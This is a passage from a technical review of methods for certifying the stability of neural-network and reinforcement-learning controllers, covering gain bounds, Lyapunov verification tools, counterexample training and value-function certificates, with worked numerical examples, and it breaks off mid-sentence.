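The closed loop then has a finite L2 gain γ. If it starts at the target, the squared size of the state, summed over time, is at most γ² times the same sum for the random exploration added to the actions. For controllable and observable linear systems, having a finite gain is equivalent to asymptotic stability. The certificate covers every policy within the limits, so it remains valid while the weights change. It also covers ReLU networks, because the limits can include the slopes on both sides of a kink.

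A stability certificate that uses the sign of a policy's slope can accept a much wider range of policies than one that uses only its size. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + u, where x is the current state and u is the action. A constant action of 1 eventually holds the state at 2, and the system amplifies no signal by more than this factor of 2, so the small-gain theorem accepts any policy with a gain below 0.5. But the policy u = kx stabilizes the system for every k between −1.5 and 0.5. A certificate that uses only the size of k must reject k = −1.4, because k = 1.4 has the same size and is unstable.

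Jin and Lavaei tested their method on a formation of four aircraft and on a model of the New England power grid. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant, an overall limit on the policy's slopes, for which they could certify stability:

| Information used | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Overall limit only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
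| Also the usual signs of the slopes | 2.5 | 1.1 |

They describe the step from 0.4 to 0.6 as a doubling, but it is an increase of half.

Training shrinks the network's weights whenever its Lipschitz constant exceeds the certified limit. Compared with the original linear controllers, the learned policies reduced the cost from 58.3 to 41.0 for the aircraft and from 50.8 to 23.9 for the grid. Without the limit, the grid policy at first performed slightly better, but it began to deteriorate after about 500 iterations and eventually lost all its gains and destabilised the system.

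The last row of the table rests on weaker evidence than the others. Jin and Lavaei determined the signs by observing the slopes during training, but the theorem requires the limits to hold at every state in the region, including states that training never visited. The bounds on the systems' non-linear parts also hold only locally. For the grid, they assume that the phase angles of connected generators differ by at most 60 degrees, and the L2 bound alone doesn't prove that the angles stay in that range.

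The certificate can also reject stable policies. Jin and Lavaei prove that their condition is exact for a broader class of controllers, in which each action is a sum of separate terms, one for each state variable. Real policies within the slope limits form a smaller class. If the program has no solution, some controller in the broader class is destabilising, but the policy being tested may still be stable.

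### Reducing the conservatism

Tighter limits on each neuron's gain (its output divided by its input) make it possible to verify more policies. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) uses limits that hold only within a chosen set of states. The gain of a tanh neuron ranges between 0 and 1 over all inputs, but is at least 0.76 for inputs between −1 and 1. The proof must also show that the state never leaves the chosen set.

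A different approach is to train the policy to satisfy the stability certificate. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) combines gradient-based reinforcement learning with a stability condition for networks with memory. Solving semidefinite programs throughout training takes a lot of computation for large networks. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) therefore proposes starting with a less computationally intensive stage that penalises violations of the stability condition at sampled points, so that the semidefinite programs have less to correct.

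*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) trains a policy first and certifies it afterwards. If certification fails, the engineer retrains with an added penalty, changes the network or starts again from a certified linear controller. A policy that is never certified may still be stable, but the paper recommends describing the policy's results as simulation evidence.

Other recent methods do not replace the neurons with ranges of gains. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a policy together with a distance metric under which neighbouring trajectories approach each other. It checks this property directly over a region, which avoids the overly conservative bounds of guarantees based on Lipschitz constants. It does not yet guarantee that trajectories stay in the region.

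In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) apply gain bounds only to the unknown parts of the system. For the network and the known equations, they use α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a function over a region and splits the region where the bounds are too loose. The certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a semidefinite program they derived for comparison. Because α,β-CROWN proves only strict inequalities, they exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, where both sides of the condition approach zero. Linear approximations are most accurate near the target, so a linear test could help to verify the excluded neighbourhood.

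## Checking a Lyapunov function for a neural-network controller

An eigenvalue test proves convergence only from states very close to the target. To show that a cart-pole recovers from a ten-degree tilt, an engineer needs a Lyapunov function and a proof that its required properties hold at every state in a region that includes the tilt. The policy is a neural network, and the Lyapunov function often is too, so engineers use a program to construct the proof.

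### What the program has to prove

The engineer chooses a box of states around the target, a candidate function V and a level c. The program then has to prove three conditions:

- *Positivity:* V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in the box.
- *Decrease:* from every state in the box with V below c, except the target itself, one step of the closed loop lowers V.
- *Containment:* that step also ends inside the box.

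If all three conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in the part of the box where V is below c stays there and converges to the target, so the region of attraction includes that whole part. In continuous time there are no steps, so the program has to show instead that V's rate of change is negative.

Engineers can easily overlook that the state may leave the box covered by the proof even as V decreases. Suppose the state has two variables, x and y, the box runs from −1 to 1 in each, and V = x² + y²/100. A step from (0.9, 0) to (0, 5) lowers V from 0.81 to 0.25 but leaves the box. The engineer can rule this out for every state in the set V < c by lowering c until the whole set lies inside the box. The largest c that works here is 0.01, which makes the set a thin ellipse covering 8% of the box. With V = x² + y², the largest such set would be a circle covering 79%. The shape of V therefore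 limits how large a region the engineer can certify, even if the policy converges from the whole box.

Many recent methods build V so that positivity holds automatically. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines V as the absolute difference between a network's outputs at the state and at the target, plus a term that grows with distance from the target. It also requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction at every step, which guarantees a rate of convergence.

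### A clipped controller, box by box

Take the doubling system x(k+1) = 2x + u again, with the policy u = −1.5x, but suppose the motor can't deliver more than 1 in either direction. Two ReLU neurons can represent this clipped policy:

h₁ = max(0, 1.5x + 1), h₂ = max(0, 2 − h₁), u = h₂ − 1.

At x = 0.4, for example, h₁ is 1.6, h₂ is 0.4 and u is −0.6. At x = 0.9, h₂ is zero and u is −1.

The closed loop halves the state when x is within ±2/3. Above 2/3 the motor is at its limit, and the next state is 2x − 1. A state that starts at 1 therefore stays there, and one that starts at 1.1 grows to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. The region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1, excluding its endpoints, and V = x² decreases everywhere in it except at zero.

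A program can prove this decrease with interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. For x between 0.7 and 0.9, h₁ lies between 2.05 and 2.35, so h₂ is zero and u is −1. The next state lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the next V is at most 0.64. The result is inconclusive because the present V could be as low as 0.49. This check compares the next V from x = 0.9 with the present V at x = 0.7.

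Splitting the interval solves the problem:

| x | Next state | Highest next V | Lowest present V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.49 | Inconclusive |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.49 | Proved |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.64 | Proved |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Proved |

Each interval must be narrower than the distance from its outer end to 1, so the intervals get shorter as they approach 1. The program needs nine of them to get from 0.7 to 0.999 and can never reach 1.

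Below 2/3, this method works only if an interval's outer end is less than 1.25 times its inner end. Covering the states from 2/3 down to 0.001 therefore takes 30 intervals, and going down to 0.000001 takes 61. An interval that contains the target, zero, always fails. V is zero at the target both before and after the step, so its change there is exactly zero, and no correct upper bound on the change over the interval can be negative. Splitting the interval doesn't help, because at least one of the pieces still contains zero.

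### Three families of solver

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The engineer asks the solver for a violation of the decrease condition, such as a state between 0.01 and 0.9 from which V does not fall. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. dReal is a common choice because it accepts sines, exponentials and the tanh function. Its proofs that no violation exists are sound, but it works to a set tolerance, so a violation it reports may be a false alarm.

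In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) cover a candidate region with small squares centred on grid points and run one dReal query per square. If a square fails, they discard its grid point and every grid point with a higher V, so the remaining region is still a level set.

*Mixed-integer programming* turns the check into an optimisation problem with some variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z can lie anywhere between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive. The solver represents its output y with an extra variable s and a switch a:

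y − s = z, 0 ≤ y ≤ Ua, 0 ≤ s ≤ −L(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

If a is 1, s must be zero and y equals z. If a is 0, y must be zero. The solver then looks for the state with the largest change in V. For the clipped controller with V = |x|, which keeps everything linear, the largest change between 0.7 and 0.9 is −0.1, at x = 0.9. The solver finds this without splitting the interval, because it uses the same x for the present and the next state.

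This encoding of the network is exact, but each neuron that might switch can double the number of cases. The system's equations may also contain curved functions, such as the sine of the pole's angle. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) replaces these functions with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, so its check can again be inconclusive.

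*Bound propagation with branch and bound* is the bounding and splitting method used in the worked example. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds instead of intervals. For the clipped controller, linear bounds show that V decreases by at least 0.16 between 0.7 and 0.9, so the program doesn't need to split that interval. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also uses bounds on slope and curvature. In the example, V decreases by 0.28 at the middle of the interval. The slope can reduce this decrease by at most 0.08 and the curvature by at most 0.03, which leaves 0.17, exactly the smallest decrease on the interval. Each box takes slightly more computation, but the program needs far fewer boxes.

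*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the states into the pieces on which a Lyapunov function V made of ReLU neurons is linear. There are finitely many pieces, and the program lists them and checks each one separately. To prove that V is positive on a piece, it only has to evaluate V at the corners. To prove that V decreases, it only has to bound the system's equations, because V has a constant slope on each piece. On an epidemic model with seven to ten state variables and no controller, the program checked valid Lyapunov functions in about three seconds each. The two top tools in a 2026 verification competition, one of them α,β-CROWN, ran for an hour on the same functions without finishing.

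Hyperlyve tests positivity and decrease but not containment, although Yarbrough and colleagues treat the whole box as certified. One of their test systems has the equations

rate of x = −x + xy, rate of y = −y,

on a box from −10 to 10 in each variable. A trajectory from (9, 9) leaves this box almost at once, and x climbs to about 2,981 before the state converges. Other researchers had already proved that this system converges from every start, but the check inside the box does not prove it for (9, 9). It proves convergence only from level sets of V that fit inside the box. The epidemic model doesn't have this problem, because its variables are infected fractions that always stay between 0 and 1.

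Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking either condition for a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm a given violation, but every known method for ruling out all violations takes exponential time in the worst case.

### The excluded ball around the target

Many methods leave a small ball around the target out of the check, because a box that touches the target always fails. Rounding errors can also hide the small decreases in V near the target. For the clipped controller, V = x² falls by 0.75x² per step near zero, which is less than a trillionth at x = 0.000001.

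Wu and colleagues show that if V falls by at least a fixed amount ζ at every step outside the ball, and can't go below zero outside it, the trajectory must enter the ball within V/ζ steps. The trajectory may leave again, but it then stays within a slightly larger level set, which shrinks with the ball. The theorem also requires the policy's action at the target to be close to the action that holds the system there.

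For the clipped controller with a ball of radius 0.01, V falls by at least 0.000075 per step outside the ball. From x = 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the state enters the ball within 10,800 steps, though it takes only eight. Bounding the decrease as a fraction of V, as in Shi and colleagues' condition, gives a much tighter bound on the number of steps. V falls by at least 20% per step up to x = 0.9, so 41 steps are enough.

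A proof of this kind can't establish asymptotic stability, a limitation that *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) notes in its own method. Suppose the clipped policy has a small error and outputs −1.5x + 0.002. The state then settles at 0.004 instead of zero, so the target is no longer an equilibrium. The proof still succeeds because V falls at every step outside the ball.

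This error also occurs in practice. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined the controllers released by the developers of an earlier method and found that none output the correct holding action at the target. One controller for a double integrator applied a force of 0.37 at the target, where the correct force was zero.

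There are several ways to prove more about the ball:

- *Use the linearised system.* *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. dReal proves the decrease away from the target, and an eigenvalue test covers the rest. The engineer also has to show that the linear approximation is good enough throughout the ball. For the clipped controller this is immediate, because the loop is exactly linear up to 2/3.
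- *Calculate a safe radius.* Bechihi and Kapnopoulos include a quadratic term in V that is certain to fall near the target. From bounds on the curvature of the system and the network, they calculate a radius within which nothing can cancel this fall. dReal then checks only the states outside that radius. They tested this on two systems with two variables and no learned controller.
- *Leave out a level set instead of a ball or box.* Li and colleagues exclude the states where V is below a small value c₁. If V falls everywhere just outside this set, no trajectory that enters it can leave. The state may still not converge to the target.
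- *Make the ball smaller.* Hyperlyve excludes a radius of 0.000001. Yarbrough and colleagues give about 0.0001 and 0.01 for two tools that use dReal, and about 0.1, after rescaling, for Li and colleagues' method. A V made of linear pieces helps here. For the clipped controller, |x| falls by half a millionth per step at x = 0.000001, which is far easier to distinguish from a rounding error than the fall in x².

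### Training on counterexamples

A failed check usually yields a counterexample, a state at which V does not fall. Researchers use these states to train V and the policy together, in a loop known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Adjust the weights of both networks until V falls at every state in a training set.
2. Search for a violation by starting from random states and following the gradient towards larger changes in V.
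3. If the search finds none, run a solver over the whole region.
4. If the solver finds a violation, add it to the training set and return to step 1. If it proves that there are none, stop.

Wu and colleagues use the solver only when the gradient search fails, because the solver is much slower. The number of counterexamples found per round also matters. On an early candidate for the three-variable Lorenz system, Hyperlyve and the competing tools each took about two seconds to find a first counterexample. The other tools stop there, but Hyperlyve found another 220 in nine seconds.

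The loop may never end, because the requested proof may be impossible. With the clipped motor, for example, every candidate fails on the interval from −1.2 to 1.2 because no policy can bring the state back from 1.1 with a force of at most 1. The loop can also end with a useless result. Shi and colleagues note that training can satisfy the conditions by making V large almost everywhere, which leaves almost no states in the region where V < c. To discourage this, they add a term to the training loss that penalises small regions.

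Training often needs a good starting point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate a linear controller. Li and colleagues use a different first stage, described below, before training on counterexamples. They tested each stage alone and both together on a cart-pole and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Counterexample training alone never produced a controller that passed any check. With the first stage alone, every sampled trajectory converged, but a gradient search still found violations of the Lyapunov conditions in every run, so the Lyapunov functions did not yet prove stability. With both stages, the controllers passed the gradient search on both systems in every run, and those for the cart-pole were also formally verified.

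Even a V without counterexamples can be hard to verify. Between 0.7 and 0.9 the clipped controller has no counterexample, so the loop would have nothing to correct. Yet the interval bound is still above zero, at 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. Shi and colleagues therefore train on the bound itself. They divide the region into boxes, compute a bound for each, and adjust both networks to bring the bounds below zero. After each pass through the data, they split the boxes that still fail. They give the final boxes to α,β-CROWN, which completes the proof.

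### How large the certified regions are

The table compares their results with the best earlier method for each system, which is counterexample training by Wu and colleagues for the cart-pole and by Yang and colleagues for the others. Each entry in the last two columns gives the volume of the certified region, then the time for the final check. Volumes are comparable only within a row, because the systems' state variables have different units.

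| System | State variables | Earlier method | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 239 in 33 s | 505 in 1.8 s |
| Steering along a path | 2 | 18.3 in 39 s | 20.8 in 3.0 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.037 in 2.2 min | 1.35 in 2.7 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 in 1.1 h | 54.4 in 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, state estimated from a sensor | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ in 0.8 h |

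Without the boxes from training, α,β-CROWN had not finished checking the system in the last row after 12 hours. The times exclude training, which takes longer with the new method on the larger systems. For the six-variable quadrotor, training and checking together took 1.5 hours with the new method and 1.2 hours with the earlier one. For the eight-variable version, they took 2.8 hours with the new method and 9 hours with the earlier one.

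Large volume ratios can also be misleading when there are many variables. The region in the last row has 164 times the volume it had before, but in eight dimensions that is less than a factor of two in each direction.

In their first stage, Li and colleagues try to find the true edge of the region of attraction using a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. They add up the state's distance from the target along the whole trajectory and scale the total to between 0 and 1. If the trajectory never converges, the total is infinite and the scaled value is 1. A step-by-step version for the clipped controller, W = tanh(0.2 × total distance), gives 0.20 for a start at 0.5, 0.52 at 0.9, 0.84 at 0.99 and 1 at the edge.

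The method trains a network to approximate a Lyapunov function, using states from both sides of the estimated boundary of the region of attraction. Random sampling would rarely pick states inside this region, because for the cart-pole it fills less than 1% of the final training box. The method also enlarges the box whenever a converging trajectory passes outside it.

| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | Volume with Zubov sampling | Type of check |
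|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof |
| Pendulum | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Search for violations |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Sampled trajectories |

Li and colleagues summarise these gains as regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, and checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. Their detailed results include slightly smaller gains, down to 2.3-fold in volume over the best earlier method and 30-fold in speed. At the other extreme, checking a two-variable oscillator took almost 11 hours with dReal and four seconds with their extended version of α,β-CROWN.

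The 150,000-fold gain is for the planar quadrotor, where they have no proof for the larger region. A gradient search found no violations, which is weaker evidence than the proofs behind the earlier figures. They did prove that trajectories can't leave a smaller level set, and that proof took 58 hours. Much of the gain comes from the choice of box. Shi and colleagues' method searches a fixed box with a volume of about 5,400, so it could not have certified a larger region, however good its controller was.

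For the 12-variable quadrotor, a longer search still found violations, but more than a million sampled trajectories all converged. If the samples were random and independent, this bounds the share of starting states that fail to converge at about three in a million.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead restrict the shape of V by using a network whose output always lies between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. This prevents the long, thin level sets of the earlier example. After certifying the training box, they check one surrounding ring after another, without retraining, until a check fails. On the pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic V. On the path-steering task, the less flexible quadratic V did better, with an average of 56 compared with 24.

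The pendulum areas also make the practical gain look larger than it is. The training box covers angles up to 12 radians in either direction, almost two full turns, and in the equations, angles a full turn apart are different states. A pendulum at 2π radians is already upright, but a controller certified from there has to rotate it a full turn back to 0.

### What the proofs depend on

The number of state variables is the most obvious limit. To finish verification, α,β-CROWN examined 12 boxes beyond those from training for the pendulum, 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor, and 2.7 billion for the eight-variable version. Li and colleagues' proof for the cart-pole, which has only four variables, still took 21 hours because in continuous time the program has to bound products of V's slope and the system's velocity, which linear bounds handle poorly. Hyperlyve's ten-variable result is for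 an epidemic model without a controller. The largest system it tested with a neural-network controller was a two-jointed robot arm with four variables, which took 53 minutes, including the search for V.

All these proofs assume that the equations are right. If the factor in the clipped example is really 2.2 instead of 2, the region of attraction shrinks to ±0.83. A state that starts at 0.9, which the proof covers, then grows to 0.98, 1.16 and 1.54. Several methods add another error by replacing continuous motion with steps of 0.05 seconds. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This makes the problem easier for the solvers, but the proof then applies to the ReLU network instead of the original equations. Random disturbances and systems known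 only from data need different methods.

Finally, the developers trained most of these controllers to be provably stable rather than to earn a reward. Shi and colleagues trained policies with eight neurons in each hidden layer, using a loss that includes violations of the Lyapunov conditions and the size of the region but not the cost on the task. Shi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli all report the size of the region and the time for the check, but not the controllers' cost on the task. The policy u = −1.01x would pass a check of this kind because it is stable, even though its cost on the unclipped doubling system is very high. If a policy has already been trained for reward and cannot be changed, the program can adjust only V, and a suitable V may be much harder to find.

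## Finding a Lyapunov function for a policy trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often supplies a candidate Lyapunov function for a fixed policy. Many algorithms train a second network, called the critic, to estimate the value function J, which is the cost the policy accumulates from each state onward. If the policy holds the system at the target at no cost, and every other state has a positive cost, then J is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The engineer still has to show that J decreases along every trajectory.

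### When the value function falls

Let c be the immediate cost at a state x, and x′ the next state. The rule that links their values, J(x) = c + γJ(x′), rearranges to

J(x′) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − c] / γ.

So J falls only where the present cost exceeds (1 − γ)J, which is a weighted average of the present cost and all future ones. The weights are 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. J rises where the future costs are higher, on weighted average, than the present one.

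Suppose the costs at successive steps of a trajectory are 1, 10 and 1, then 0 once it rests at the target. With γ = 0.5, the discounted remaining cost J takes the values 6.25, 10.5, 1 and 0, so it rises at the first step even though the trajectory reaches the target after three. Without discounting, the remaining cost is 12, 11, 1 and 0, which falls at every step. A pendulum with a weak motor can behave like this because it has to swing back and forth before it reaches the top.

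For the doubling system, J falls exactly when the optimal policy stabilizes the system. With one state variable, every quadratic Lyapunov candidate is a positive multiple of x², so if one falls, they all do. At γ = 0.5 the optimal policy's immediate cost, 2.64x², exceeds (1 − γ)J, which is 1.78x², so J falls. The two are equal at γ = 1/3, the true stability threshold derived earlier.

With two variables, J can fail to be a Lyapunov function even when the closed loop is stable. In the example by de Brusse and colleagues where the optimal policy is stable for γ above 0.12, J falls along every trajectory only when γ is at least 0.97. Between those values, the closed loop converges, but J rises from some states.

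### Adding a quadratic term

Postoyan and colleagues repair the candidate by adding a quadratic function W to J. They look for a W that satisfies, for every state and every action,

W(x′) − W(x) ≤ c − xᵀS₁x,

where S₁ is a matrix that makes xᵀS₁x positive away from the target. A semidefinite program can search for W and S₁, because the condition takes the form of linear matrix inequalities. Adding the changes in J and W shows that J + W falls wherever

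((1 − γ)/γ) J(x) < xᵀS₁x.

The added term matters most when the cost ignores part of the state. For example, if a cart's cost depends only on its position and the force, the immediate cost is zero when the cart coasts through the target at speed, so J cannot fall at that point, but W can.

The test cannot assume that J is known at each γ, so it replaces J with the larger undiscounted value, which is 4.24x² for the doubling system. For that system, the best S₁ approaches 1 and W approaches zero. The condition becomes 4.24(1 − γ)/γ < 1, which holds for γ above 0.809. The policy is stable from γ = 1/3 upwards, so the gap between 1/3 and 0.809 comes from the test, which ignores the cost of the action and overestimates J.

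De Brusse and colleagues remove the gap for linear systems by allowing the added quadratic term to be negative in some directions. A suitable term then exists exactly when the optimal policy is stable. They also give a simpler test that certifies their two-variable example for γ of at least 0.30. They point out that if the model is known, computing the eigenvalues shows directly whether the policy is stable. Tests based on the value function are useful mainly when an algorithm has learned that function.

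### Letting the function rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues relax the requirement that V fall at every step. Their generalised Lyapunov function only has to satisfy

w₁V(x₁) + w₂V(x₂) + … + w_M V(x_M) < V(x),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the weights are non-negative and add up to at least 1. In the example with costs 1, 10 and 1, J fails the one-step condition at the start. With M = 2 and both weights equal to 0.5, it passes, because the average of 10.5 and 1 is 5.75, which is below 6.25.

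The condition implies convergence because a weighted sum of this kind can be below V(x) only if at least one of the M later values is below V(x). Applying the condition again from that later state, and repeating this, gives a sequence of states along which V keeps falling. Between consecutive states in this sequence, the trajectory has at most M − 1 steps in which to move away.

An ordinary Lyapunov function can prove anything that a multi-step certificate can. When the certificate uses two constant weights that add up to 1, the function V(x) + w₂V(x₁) falls at every step. In the example, its values are 11.5, 11, 1 and 0. Long and colleagues give a similar formula that allows any positive factor below 0.5 on the second term in this case, but that range is too permissive, because with a factor of 0.1 the sum rises from 7.3 to 10.6. The practical advantage of the multi-step condition is that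 a simpler V can satisfy it.

For the doubling system, they combine the condition with matrix inequalities like those above. Their two-step test, with weights 0.77 and 0.23, certifies stability for γ above 0.6229, and larger values of M bring this bound closer to 1/3.

| Test on the doubling system | Certifies γ above |
|---|---|
| One-step matrix inequalities | 0.8090 |
| Two-step matrix inequalities | 0.6229 |
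| J compared with the full immediate cost | 0.3333 |
| True threshold | 0.3333 |

The function x² is a classical Lyapunov function for this closed loop at every γ above 1/3. The one-step figure therefore reflects a limitation of the inequalities used to search for a Lyapunov function, although Long and colleagues present it as a limitation of classical Lyapunov analysis.

The two-step figure also needs caution, because the printed inequality subtracts a matrix that the derivation requires adding. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the printed inequality would certify stability for every γ above about 0.08, including γ = 0.2, where the optimal policy makes the state diverge. This sign error does not affect the multi-step condition itself or the neural-network results below, which test that condition directly.

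### Sampled tests on trained policies

For a neural-network policy, Long and colleagues start from the critic's estimate of J and train a second network to correct it. The candidate is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where φ is the correction and 0 is the target. This form guarantees that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, even if the critic's estimate is wrong. A third network chooses the M weights separately for each state. Training simulates M steps from many random states and penalises every state from which the weighted average does not fall by at least 2%.

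Since the weights can depend on the state, the network can put all the weight on the lowest of the M values. The condition then only requires V to drop below its current value once within M steps. If the closed loop converges from the whole region and M is large enough, even the squared distance to the target satisfies the condition. A larger M makes V easier to find, but each check covers a longer simulated run.

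They tested the method on two swing-up tasks, a pendulum and a cart-pole. The pendulum's motor can supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the policy has to build up momentum. With M = 15, the pendulum certificates for policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC (an algorithm that plans with a learned model) passed at all 10,000 sampled states. With M = 20, the cart-pole certificates for SAC and TD-MPC passed at all 1,000,000 sampled states. PPO has no cart-pole certificate because its policy failed to stabilise the system from some starting states.

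These checks cover only sampled states, so they are not proofs. If the states were random and independent, the rule of 3/N would put the 95% upper confidence bound on violations at 0.03% of the pendulum's states and 0.0003% of the cart-pole's. For the pendulum, 0.03% of the state space is an area of about 0.03, the area of a disc with a radius of 0.1.

The share of starting states that fail to converge could be much larger than the share of states that violate the condition. Trajectories from all over the state space pass near the target, so a small patch of violations there could affect most of them.

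The checks also exclude a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, because trained policies often settle near the target instead of at it. A cart at rest with the pole upright, almost half a metre from the target position, is inside the larger ball, so the certificate does not show that it moves closer.

### Formal proof with joint training

Long and colleagues also trained policies and Lyapunov functions together and verified the results with α,β-CROWN. Here they fixed the weights in advance and used at most three steps, because proofs with learned, state-dependent weights still require too much computation for existing tools. The table gives the volume of the certified region.

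| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Steering along a path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The volume doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10% for the other two systems. Verification took longer with more steps because the program has to bound every intermediate state. The certified region also guarantees less than an ordinary level set. A trajectory that starts inside converges to the target but may leave the region for up to M − 1 steps on the way, so the certificate is not enough for applications where the state must stay inside.

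This pendulum is much easier to control than the one in the sampled tests. Its motor can supply about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it can lift the pendulum without first swinging it back and forth. The formal proof therefore does not cover swing-up behaviour, where the multi-step condition seems most useful.

Other factors affect the size of the certified region more than M does. The method of Li and colleagues requires V to decrease at all times, yet it certified a region about 33 times as large as the three-step one, on what appears to be the same pendulum.

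### Recomputing the cost without discounting

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the policy but discard its discounted value function. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, sum the squared distance to the target along each trajectory without discounting. The sum falls at each step by the current squared distance. If the target is locally exponentially stable, the sum is finite inside the region of attraction and infinite outside it, so its level sets can in principle fill that region.

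Their policies control orientation and position. The simplest task is to turn an object in a plane, which involves a single angle, and the hardest is to move and turn it in space, which involves six variables. The object has no momentum, because each action directly sets its next movement. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the policy's output at the target from all its outputs, so that the target becomes an equilibrium.
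2. Estimate the eigenvalues there, and reject the policy if any has a magnitude above 0.99.
3. Train a network so that its value at each state equals the squared distance plus its value at the next state. Near the target, where the decrease is too small to learn, use the quadratic function calculated from the linearised loop.
4. Search for states where the function fails to fall or the trajectory leaves the studied region, and lower the level until the search finds none.

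Nine of the 48 policies failed the eigenvalue test, including all six trained with SAC and TD3 to move and turn an object in space. Those six settled close to the target without reaching it. After the researchers corrected the offset, the target was an unstable equilibrium, so no Lyapunov function can exist for those loops.

For 31 of the 39 policies that passed, the plain squared distance certified essentially the whole region studied, at least on the samples, so no learned function was needed. The learned function certified a larger region for the other eight.

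The learned function made a bigger difference when the actuators were faulty, for instance when they pushed along axes rotated by up to 40 degrees. Tariq and colleagues selected 55 loops with faulty actuators because simpler functions fell short on them, so the results are weak evidence of how much the learned function would help with a typical fault. On these loops, it recovered a median of 99.9% of the region indicated by long simulations, against 59% for the squared distance.

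The faults also show that a certificate can fail while the policy still works. On 21 of the 32 loops with rotated axes, the region calculated for the healthy actuators no longer satisfied the Lyapunov conditions, yet every sampled trajectory still converged. Engineers would then need a new certificate, but they may be able to keep the policy.

Tariq and colleagues proved their regions only for the task with a single angle, using interval arithmetic, and relied on samples and searches for the other tasks. Training a function for a faulty loop took 2.5 to 6.7 hours, while estimating the region by simulation took less than an hour. The learned function has the advantage that each condition involves only one step, so the computation needed to check it doesn't grow with the time a trajectory takes to converge.

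### Building a local stabiliser into the policy

The six policies that settled near their target illustrate how a neural network can closely match a stabilising policy everywhere and still have the wrong slope at the target. For example, the policy u = −1.5x stabilises the doubling system. Adding 0.01 sin(60x) changes the policy's output by at most 0.01, but changes its slope at zero from −1.5 to −0.9. The closed loop then multiplies small deviations by 1.1, and the state settles at about 0.017 or −0.017 instead of zero.

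*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* calls this behaviour practical stability. The paper proves that a neural policy close enough to the optimal one has this property when the discount factor is high enough. To obtain asymptotic stability, it makes the policy match a linear controller near the target:

1. While SAC trains the policy, record how the system moves whenever it is close to the target, first with no action and then with some.
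2. Fit a linear model to these records.
3. Calculate the optimal linear controller for that model, which is known to be stable.
4. Add a penalty to the policy's training loss for any difference between its slopes at the target and those of the linear controller.
5. After training, subtract the policy's output at the target, and use its average action without random exploration.

The policy's slopes need not match the linear controller's exactly. Eigenvalues change continuously with the slopes, so a policy with close enough slopes is also locally stable. Away from the target, the policy can keep the behavior learned through reinforcement learning.

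In simulations of a pendulum, a cart-pole, and quadrotors in two and three dimensions, ordinary SAC reached a small neighbourhood of the target but did not settle. The modified policies converged in all 50 plotted trajectories on each system. The formal proof covers only the pendulum, whose policy has two layers of 16 neurons. It uses the quadratic function

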